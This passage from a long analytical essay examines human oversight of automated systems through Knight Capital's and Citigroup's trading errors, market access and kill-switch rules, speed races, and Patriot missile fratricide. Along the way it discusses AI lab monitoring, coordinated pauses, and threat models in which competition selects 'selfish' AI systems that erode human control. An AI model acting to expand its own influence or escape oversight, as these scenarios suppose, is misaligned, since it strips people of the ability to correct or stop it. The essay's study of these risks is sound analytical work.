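| 15 minutes | $153 million | $31 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | $460 million |

In the invented case, more than 90 percent of the loss comes after the rollback. An eightfold increase is probably too high, since some of the 212 orders had already triggered Power Peg on the eighth server, but even with a smaller increase, the early minutes would have cost less than the average.

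Much of Knight's loss also depended on the prices at which it could get rid of its positions, so the loss per trade was not fixed. A large position is usually harder to sell without pushing the price down, which is another reason to think that an early stop would have saved more than the constant rate implies.

### What the Market Access Rule required

Regulators had foreseen this kind of accident. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted Rule 15c3-5 (the Market Access Rule), describes a hypothetical faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people took two minutes to notice, the program could send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The rule therefore requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange.

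A broker's controls must block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a pre-set credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that appear to be mistakes, including duplicates and orders outside set limits on price or size. The broker must keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

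By August 2012 the rule had been fully in force for eight months. The SEC found that Knight had breached it in several ways:

- Knight had checks at earlier stages of its system but no adequate check on what left the router, such as a comparison of outgoing child orders with incoming parent orders.
- It had a limit on the price of orders, but this did not apply to orders that customers had sent before the opening for the day's first auction, which included the 212.
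- It had no firm-wide capital limit that automatically blocked orders. The monitoring screen displayed trades only after they had happened.
- Its written description of its controls was incomplete, and its reviews never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

The chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012, but it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, wording the SEC attributed to a drafting error. He and the eight senior employees who had reported to him believed that the controls did comply. The rule relies heavily on such self-assessment, which helps little when a firm has overlooked the component that fails.

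Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system without considering whether others could send mistaken orders. The firm eventually paid $12 million, far less than its 2012 trading loss, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

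### Why a limit can do what a person cannot

A pre-set limit works before anyone knows what has gone wrong. If Knight had linked its router to a firm-wide limit of $50 million on unexpected positions, they would have reached the limit in about 20 seconds, at the average rate of about $148 million a minute. A loss of the same 7 percent would have cost Knight about $3.5 million. A person watching the screen could hardly have confirmed in 20 seconds that the figures were real.

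Comparing child orders with their parent would have worked even better, because it would have blocked the first unnecessary order. Both controls were technically feasible for Knight. One of its trading groups already had some strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded a profit or loss limit.

The limit is hard to choose because a low one blocks genuine orders on a busy day and a high one lets expensive mistakes through. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) leaves the amount to a broker's "reasonable business judgment", but the broker must be able to justify it and keep it under review.

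### European kill functions

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) also requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange. Firms must know which program and which trader or client each order came from, so that they can cancel some orders and leave the rest.

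The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button, provided that one decision can withdraw all its orders at once. At Knight, this would have removed the question of who had to agree to withdraw the orders. That question matters as much for shutting down AI models as for trading programs.

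Cancelling unexecuted orders alone would have done little for Knight, because the router would have sent more and the trades already made would have stood. The regulation therefore also requires firms to be able to shut down the trading program without disrupting the market. It requires an automatic limit on how many times a strategy can repeat, and a system that reaches the limit stays disabled until a designated employee turns it back on. Monitoring systems must issue alerts within five seconds, and a person designated by senior management must review important software changes before they are made. A careful review might have caught the server Knight missed.

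### Citigroup's mistaken sale of May 2022

Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU, but they did not prevent a large mistake at Citigroup's London trading firm on May 2, 2022. A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of share index units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

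The trader checked the total, but a data feed was down and the software had replaced the missing index price with −1. The screen therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that the software allowed traders to override, then clicked "OK" on another box that showed the total as about $196 billion.

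Some limits did work. "Hard blocks", which a trader cannot override, rejected any order in a single share above $2 billion or 200 million shares, removing $248 billion from the sale. Missing data and closed markets removed another $7 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell gradually over the day. Further controls suspended most of those orders, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales.

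A person in the loop at Citigroup approved the order twice, and two monitoring teams were on the loop. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, one team was covering for colleagues on leave and did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As the market fell, its staff phoned other desks and checked the news to find out why. The other team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team reported the problem by email 20 minutes after the sale had ended.

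The trader noticed at 9:07, while checking something else, and cancelled the order at 9:10:30 after several attempts. The stopping time was just under 14 minutes, including more than ten before the trader noticed. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million a minute. Cancelling was much more useful here than it would have been at Knight, because the program was selling slowly and most of the order had not yet been executed.

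The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of the sale. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but nobody had extended it to London. Another control suspended sales of a share after a large price move. Staff had raised its threshold from 5 to 15 percent during the turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it until after the accident.

In both accidents, individual orders also passed their checks while the total was badly wrong. In non-binding guidance issued in February 2026 and available from the Dutch regulator AFM, ESMA (2026) expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, a check Knight lacked. ESMA also recommends that traders be required to take an active step to dismiss a warning, such as re-entering the order's details.

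Even a working limit on total value catches only mistakes that exceed it. Eleven days after the accident, Citigroup gave its London desk a hard block of $4 billion, the same as New York's. An order for the $1.4 billion of shares it had sold by mistake would still be well below that limit.

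## The race for speed in trading and the argument that competition makes autonomy unavoidable

Knight and Citigroup both let software send orders faster than anyone could check them, and so did their competitors. According to a common argument, they had little choice, and armies and AI companies will soon have little choice either. It runs as follows:

1. Acting faster gives an advantage over rivals.
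2. Waiting for a person's approval takes time.
3. Whoever insists on approval therefore loses ground to rivals who do not.
4. No agreement to keep people in the loop can hold, because each party gains by breaking it.

If all of this is true, human approval will disappear wherever rivals compete on speed, even if they would all prefer to keep it. Trading is the best place to test the argument because exchanges record when each order arrives, and economists have used these records to measure the race for speed.

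### Who makes the argument

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense who promoted AI in the American military, raised the military version of the argument when he asked how the United States should respond if competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster. Scharre quoted him in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Scharre fears an arms race in speed, in which armies automate decisions against their own judgment because the enemy has done so. He had already compared war with stock trading in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), where he warned that battlefields have no circuit breakers.

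Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the argument in evolutionary terms. Natural selection occurs when things vary, pass on their traits and succeed to different degrees. AI systems meet these conditions because companies copy and adapt the ones that perform best. A system that does more without asking permission may earn more, so firms will install more like it. Hendrycks expects this process to favour "selfish" systems, but the word need not imply a motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), written with two colleagues, defines a trait as selfish if it expands AI's influence to people's detriment. One example is an AI that helps people build a more intelligent successor that they understand less well.

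Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, imagined where this might end in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story, companies automate one management task after another until a web of firms produces and trades goods with no people involved. Each step benefits the company that takes it, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. Eventually the firms use up resources that people need to live, though nobody designed any of them to do harm.

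Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take this argument furthest in *The future of AI is already written*. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they believe that physical constraints and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people develop. Inventors often arrive at the same idea independently. For example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Attempts to hold back a useful technology tend to fail. When Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, smugglers took the designs abroad.

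They also answer counterexamples. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job. Human cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation without it is weak evidence that competition can be resisted. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because nothing else can replace them, and several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. They put AI that replaces workers in the same class, because a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with no one there.

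Their history supports a narrower claim than the essay's title. Simultaneous invention suggests that a technology will arrive once its ingredients exist, but not that people must use it in a particular way. Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. A requirement for human approval regulates use, so it could survive even if they are right about the invention of autonomous AI.

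The other writers do not call the outcome inevitable, and their warnings would be pointless if it were. Scharre believes militaries can choose how they automate, and Hendrycks recommends institutions that reward cooperation and constraints on AI systems.

### The race between trading machines

On most exchanges, a computer handles orders one at a time as they arrive. Suppose a market maker offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00, and public news then makes them worth £10.02. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while five other firms try to buy at the old price. If all six are equally fast, the cancellation has a one-in-six chance of arriving first. Otherwise the market maker loses £20 to a firm that had the same information. Economists call this latency arbitrage. Market makers cover such losses by offering everyone slightly worse prices.

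Budish, Cramton and Shim measured one such race, between Chicago and New York, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2013, revised for publication in 2015). They compared the price of the E-Mini, the futures contract at the centre of the Flash Crash, with that of an exchange-traded fund that holds shares in the same 500 companies. The two prices move almost together over an hour but barely move together over a millisecond, because news takes time to travel between the cities. A firm that reacts first can buy in the cheaper market and sell in the more expensive one.

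Between 2005 and 2011, heavy spending by firms cut the median length of these opportunities from 97 milliseconds to 7. One company spent about $300 million on a cable between the two cities, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Yet the median profit per opportunity stayed at about 0.08 index points, or $4 for each E-Mini contract. Competition raised the speed a firm needed to capture that profit but did not reduce the profit itself, as it normally would.

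Even the 97 milliseconds of 2005 were less than half the time people needed to press a button in the experiment by Woods and colleagues. People had therefore stopped competing on speed before the measurements began, and the economists were measuring competition between machines.

Aquilina and colleagues found more detailed evidence in the messages that the London Stock Exchange received over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted an event as a race when several firms tried to take or cancel the same offer, at least one succeeded and at least one failed, and the attempts came too close together for any firm to have been reacting to another.

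The average race was worth only about half a tick (the smallest step by which a price can change), but races were so frequent that Aquilina and colleagues estimate they act as a tax of roughly 0.5 basis points on trading, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of the wins and losses. Eliminating the races would reduce the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17 percent. The sums at stake across the world's stock markets come to about $5 billion a year, though this figure is the least certain because it is extrapolated from two months' data from one exchange.

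Speed is profitable in trading, and slower firms lose to faster ones. Most of the races lasted only microseconds, so a firm that spent five extra microseconds checking its orders would lose many races. Firms stopped requiring human approval long ago, and they are now tempted to remove automatic checks of the kind that Knight lacked.

Regulators have dealt with the temptation to skip checks by making them mandatory. Before the Market Access Rule, some American brokers let customers send orders to an exchange with no checks, which put customers of more careful brokers at a disadvantage. The rule requires every broker with market access to check orders, so checking alone no longer puts a broker behind its competitors. Knight's accident shows that firms may comply badly, but each firm's incentive to cheat did not make the rule collapse.

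### Two firms and a change of rule

An invented example shows why two competitors can end up in a situation neither wants. Two firms compete for trading opportunities worth $100,000 a day. Each can have a person approve every trade or let its software act alone. If both make the same choice, they are equally fast and split the money. If only one keeps approval, it gets $10,000 and its faster competitor gets $90,000. Acting without approval also costs a firm an average of $20,000 a day in errors that a person would have caught.

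| Firm A | Firm B | Daily result when speed pays (A / B) | Daily result when speed earns nothing (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps approval | Keeps approval | $50,000 / $50,000 | $50,000 / $50,000 |
| Drops approval | Keeps approval | $70,000 / $10,000 | $30,000 / $50,000 |
| Keeps approval | Drops approval | $10,000 / $70,000 | $50,000 / $30,000 |
| Drops approval | Drops approval | $30,000 / $30,000 | $30,000 / $30,000 |

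When speed is profitable, Firm A earns more without approval whatever Firm B does. If B keeps approval, A can earn $70,000 by dropping it instead of $50,000 by keeping it. If B drops approval, A can earn $30,000 by dropping it too, instead of $10,000. B has the same incentive, so both firms drop approval and earn $30,000 each, although they could have earned $50,000 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

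Now suppose the exchange changes its rules so that the faster firm no longer gets a larger share. Each firm takes $50,000 in trades whatever it does, and the only effect of dropping approval is to add $20,000 in errors. Both firms therefore keep approval, though they are as greedy and as suspicious of each other as before.

The outcome also depends on the cost of errors. When speed pays, dropping approval brings a firm an extra $40,000 in trades, whatever its rival does. If errors cost the firm more than that, it is better off keeping approval, even though it loses races. The pressure to drop approval is therefore greatest where errors cost little or somebody else pays for them. Suppose errors cost $60,000 a day, but half of that falls on other investors. The firm counts only its own $30,000 and drops approval. If a court or regulator made it pay the full amount, it would keep approval.

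Two patient firms that compete every day might also keep approval without any regulator. The first to drop it gains $20,000 that day, but once its rival follows the next day, it earns $20,000 a day less than when both firms kept approval. By the third day it is worse off than if it had held back. This works only if the firms can see each other's choices, and a trading firm normally cannot see whether a person approved its rival's order.

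The example assumes that trading opportunities last long enough for a person to approve them, unless a rival takes them first. Many would disappear sooner, and a firm might drop human approval to catch those even if it had no competitors.

### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues proposed a real rule with much the same effect. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders over a short interval and then processes them together at a single price. The slides titled *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* suggest an interval of a tenth or a hundredth of a second, which is very short for a person but long for a computer.

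With an interval of a tenth of a second, being five microseconds faster helps only if news arrives in the last five microseconds of the interval, which happens about one time in 20,000. If the news arrives earlier, all the firms get their orders in and have to outbid one another. In the example of the shares offered at £10.00, they would push the price up to about £10.02, and the market maker would lose almost nothing. *The high-frequency trading arms race* (2015) concludes that the auction makes firms compete on price instead of speed.

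They also told the CFTC that batching would leave more orders waiting in the market and make small flash crashes less likely, which is a prediction from their theory. CME's five-second pause during the Flash Crash also ended with an auction, and buyers returned, which is at least encouraging.

Few exchanges have tried frequent auctions as an alternative to continuous trading. Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions every few seconds for years but switched to continuous trading in March 2020. In Europe, Cboe has offered auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second since 2015, alongside continuous markets that still handle far more trading. Exchanges have little reason to end the race, because they earn money by selling fast connections and data to the firms taking part.

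The American exchange IEX instead delays orders by 350 microseconds by passing them through 38 miles of coiled cable. It does not delay its own price updates, so when a share's price moves on another exchange, IEX can reprice certain customers' orders before a fast trader's order gets through the cable and exploits the outdated price. Without this exemption, the delay would not change who wins a race, because it would slow everybody equally.

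The SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016, over objections from competitors. Edwin Hu, an economist at the SEC, reported in 2018 that the change had not harmed the wider market and seemed to have improved it somewhat. The results were less encouraging in Canada, where the Alpha exchange introduced a delay of one to three milliseconds in 2015 but exempted some traders' orders. Chen, Foley and colleagues found in *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017) that Alpha's liquidity providers benefited while trading on other Canadian exchanges became more expensive. The effects of a speed bump therefore depend heavily on its design, and one that helps its own exchange may harm others.

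None of these rules would bring back human approval, because even a tenth of a second is less than half of a person's reaction time. The rules take away the reward for being microseconds faster, which would make it easier for firms to take time for thorough automatic checks. To make human approval practical as well, the exchange would have to hold auctions minutes or hours apart. That is possible, since exchanges already open and close the day with auctions for which people can enter orders well in advance. But investors would have to wait to trade, and a fund that needed to hedge against a falling market would bear the risk in the meantime. Exchanges adopted immediate trading partly to avoid such problems, and not only because of the race.

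### Slow adoption, later review and restraint

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly rather than in a headlong race, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish between what AI can do and how quickly organisations put it to use. Factories, for example, needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect much human work to shift to supervising AI. They argue that poorly controlled systems will often make too many errors to be worth buying.

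This is the case of high error costs in the two-firm example, and it probably describes hospitals and airlines well. It fits AI companies less well, because they can use a new model without persuading outside customers. OpenAI executive Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI agents could already do some tasks that take skilled researchers several days. A laboratory that benefits from such work has a reason to hand more of it to agents quickly.

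Another reply is that oversight can happen after the act. A bank can let a payment go and review it an hour later if it can still get the money back, so it gives up much less control by acting fast. Limits that people set in advance, such as Citigroup's hard blocks, also reduce this loss of control, since software can check them far faster than a person could.

OpenAI, for example, monitors its own agents as they work and does not make them wait for approval. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring uses about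 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

A 20 percent surcharge is still a competitive disadvantage, but a much smaller one than waiting for a person to approve every step. The greater weakness of later review is that harm can continue for an hour, and Knight Capital nearly went bankrupt in 45 minutes. Later review can therefore replace approval only where an hour's mistakes are recoverable.

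Rivals have also held back in some cases. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, the American and Chinese presidents, affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not binding, and neither country can inspect the other's command system. But while Barnett and colleagues use nuclear weapons to show that restraint fails, the countries that built them have still kept people in charge of launching them. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre also observed that warships have had automatic defence modes since at least the 1980s, but that militaries have seldom used them in conflict. He added that senior American officers still want people in control.

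In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Drago argues that people can advance some technologies ahead of others even if they cannot stop progress altogether. Kulveit, also replying to Mechanize in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that Mechanize's essay leaves out the possibility that humanity could get better at acting together, though he admits that it is not very coordinated at present. Both are right that the essay does not prove inevitability, but neither identifies an agreement that would bind today's AI companies.

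### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

AI companies race mainly over how quickly they develop new models, which affects oversight because people need time to learn how a model behaves before they can supervise it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI researchers were among the signers of a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for coordination to slow it.

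By September Lehane was asking for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, because technical work inside individual laboratories would not be enough. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed score until they understood their models properly and had better tools to monitor them.

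Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, adopted the idea on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable AI can become relative to people, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improve. A laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In the two-firm example, both firms would agree to keep approval, but neither could see whether the other was doing so.

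Perplexity also captures only part of what makes a model powerful. It reflects what the model learns from predicting text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it much more capable without improving its perplexity. The training that OpenAI paused for two weeks in August was reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity alone would probably have missed the training that worried the company most, which may be why Pachocki wants other measurements too.

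OpenAI argues that companies must share the same rules because a cautious company would otherwise fall behind. It points to its own pause in September, made "at a real competitive cost". Its August announcement also mentioned great cost and delays to research, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. OpenAI has not quantified these sacrifices.

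Other evidence suggests that OpenAI lost little ground from its August pause. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that about three weeks after announcing the pause, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them. By late November, its newest models were producing results on open problems in mathematics. Altman had also said, according to Stanciuc, that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do.

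At least one competitor also held back. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reported that Anthropic postponed part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the wait could grow longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). This wait resembles IEX's speed bump, but it slows only Anthropic.

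In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepts that competition can lower safety standards but believes that it can also raise them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. This is a company's flattering account of itself, and it applies best to practices that recruits and customers can see. But it identifies a benefit of caution that the two-firm example leaves out. Amodei also proposes laws that would limit the pace for everyone.

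Pauses of a few weeks cannot show what would happen to a company that stopped for a year while its rivals continued, so OpenAI's claim remains plausible but untested for longer pauses. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described a more modest aim in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that laboratories need enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they take it by choice or because they have to, and that no fixed delay is right.

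*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes how companies might take that time together. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If one model failed, its developer would pause and notify the others, which would pause related work until they had dealt with the danger. The companies could do this voluntarily, by contract, through a shared auditor or because a law required it. Voluntary pausing is the quickest to arrange but also the easiest to abandon. Companies may also fear that competition authorities would treat an agreement to hold back products as collusion. A legal requirement would remove that problem. Altman has discussed several proposals with his staff, but according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, OpenAI will probably find it hard to get every leading developer to agree.

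### Where competition leaves a choice

In trading, a faster machine beats a slower one, and no firm could compete in the fastest markets with a person approving each order. But an agreement to limit this competition can hold, because regulators can see the orders, fine the firms and impose the same rules on every exchange in a country. Market design largely determines how much firms earn from speed, and people could change that design if they were willing to accept slower trading.

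AI development could become more like trading. Governments can regulate the few companies with the most capable models, and Lehane and Amodei both want them to. An agreement between countries would be harder to enforce. Amodei thinks a complete stop is infeasible, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, though he also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety. For now, the belief that caution would ruin a company is based more on companies' fears than on anything that has happened to one of them.

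The argument that competition makes autonomy unavoidable hardly applies to public administration. An office that calculates benefit debts will not lose claimants to a rival if it checks each case. It may drop human checks to save money, but that is a budget choice.

The argument applies best to war, because no authority can impose a pause on both sides and neither side can easily verify what the other's software is doing. Even in war, a fast system that makes bad decisions may lose to a slower one that makes good ones, so Work's question has no general answer. It is most pressing in missile defence, where a crew may have only seconds to act even if its government has thought carefully about the rules.

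## Patriot missile batteries in 2003 and the risk of automated escalation

The Patriot is an American air defence system with a radar, a control trailer and several missile launchers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews used it to protect troops from Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that they fired at all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none caused damage. But Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. An officer approved the launch that destroyed a British Tornado. The missiles that hit an American F/A-18 launched automatically after an officer gave an order that he thought would only ready the launchers.

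### One minute to identify a Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on March 23, an RAF Tornado was descending towards an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry.

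The crew checked whether the aircraft was friendly by sending an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, but received no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for another signal that all coalition aircraft used. The lieutenant in charge was 22 and fresh out of training, Scharre writes in *Army of None*, his book on autonomous weapons. She radioed other Patriot units to ask whether they could see the apparent missile. None could, but their radars may have been in the wrong place to see it. Her battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so she had no wider picture of the airspace.

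The software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover the many types in use around the world, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The lieutenant could have prevented the launch, because in this mode the launchers could not fire without approval. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, since the board expected the software to reclassify the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew. The Army had also trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense".

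### An order that launched two missiles

Patriot also has an automatic mode, in which the launchers fire unless a person stops them. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces this mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, considers the mode reasonable for Safeguard but not for Patriot, which operates at lower altitudes, where the radar picture is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely.

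After the Tornado was lost, the Army required crews to approve every shot at an anti-radiation missile and to keep their launchers on standby. Batteries could still use automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. On April 2 this arrangement failed:

1. Patriot units had spread out in a line along the road to Baghdad, which was not their usual formation. Their radars probably interfered with one another and produced a false track of a ballistic missile.
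2. The track appeared on a battery's screen and at its battalion's command post.
3. An officer at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the battery to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that it was in automatic mode.
4. As soon as the launchers were ready, they fired two missiles.
5. The missiles' own sensors searched for the ballistic missile, which did not exist, and found an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy. They killed him.

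White's transponder was working and the radar had correctly identified his jet as an aircraft, but neither protected him because nobody had aimed at the jet.

A person could still have aborted the missiles in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley thought this unfair because the crew believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile, and he doubts they knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft. Being able to abort missiles in flight helps only if the operator has a reason to do it and enough time to act.

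*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) is an account by a Texas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion before the shootdown. According to his sources, the crew could have opened a display showing whether the target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the launchers fired before anyone checked. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen showed White's flight leader as a ballistic missile. That crew had more time, so they examined the data and held their fire despite orders to launch. The sequence is hard to confirm because some of Riggs's sources are anonymous and the battalion's data recorders were not working.

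### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. If the software mistook one flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would classify 99.995 percent of flights correctly and still report about two false missiles alongside the nine real ones. If crews fired at every reported missile, about two of their eleven targets would be coalition aircraft.

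That is also Hawley's count of the actual engagements. *Machine Failing* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, counts three incidents in twelve because it includes an American F-16 whose pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked onto him. False tracks were far more common than in the example. Riggs reports hundreds of them, and saw an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into a command post shouting at the soldiers not to shoot.

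Many of the faults were known before the war. Testers had found that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody had corrected the problem or covered it in crews' training. A battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, but the Army had not told the units in Kuwait. Ding therefore blames the way the Army buys software more than he blames the crews. Soldiers tested the system only when development was nearly complete and changes were expensive. He doubts that more experienced operators could have done much better with so little time and information.

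Hawley gives more weight to training. He had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode. After the shootdowns, a general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at this kind of supervision, as Bainbridge had found in industrial plants. He argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even if the rules require human control.

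### What the Army changed

After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes but made Patriot almost useless against ballistic missiles, because units often had no time to ask. No more of these missiles came, which Hawley attributes to luck.

In the ten or so days between the destruction of the Tornado and that of the F/A-18, the Army made changes to address the error that had killed the Tornado's crew, but it did not address the false tracks. Still, Scharre argues that people limited the damage, because a fully autonomous system with the same faults could have kept shooting at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles.

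The Army later added checks on decisions to fire and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. The British board's reviewer recommended testing every aircraft's transponder after take-off and fitting a cockpit warning for every type of failure. But Hawley reported in 2017 that Patriot training was not much longer than before and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

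None of this could help the dead airmen, so the recoverable share in the formula for lasting loss was zero. The military took more than 20 months to release its findings on White's death, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want the soldiers punished.

In December 2024 an American cruiser shot down another F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected safely, according to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down*, an article for the defence publisher Janes.

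### How a flash war might start

In 2003 only one side had automated defences of this kind. Scharre worries that if both sides had them, the result could be a "flash war", in which automated forces respond to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before people can stop it, much as selling by some programs triggered selling by others in the Flash Crash of 2010.

Scharre's argument depends on several differences between war and ordinary accidents. Enemies do not share their software, so neither side can test in advance how the two systems will interact, and each has reason to deceive the other's system. Every copy of a program may make the same mistake at once, whereas thousands of soldiers are unlikely to. People can also follow vague instructions, such as an order to defend themselves without starting a war. A financial exchange can halt trading, but Scharre points out that war has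 no arbiter to call "time out".

In a hypothetical exchange, one side's system fires ten rockets by mistake. The other side's software replies ten seconds later with 20 percent more, and each side keeps answering in the same way. After 30 replies, or five minutes, a single salvo contains about 2,400 rockets. If people took an hour over each reply, reaching that size would take 30 hours, which would give governments time to talk. If each reply were instead 20 percent smaller than the last, the tenth would contain about one rocket, however fast the machines were. Whether the exchange escalates therefore depends on the rules people give their systems, and speed reduces the time they have to notice bad rules.

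Real forces would also run out of rockets or targets, so a flash war would not necessarily escalate indefinitely. But even a short one could do enough damage that governments felt they had to continue fighting.

### Two false alarms with time to think

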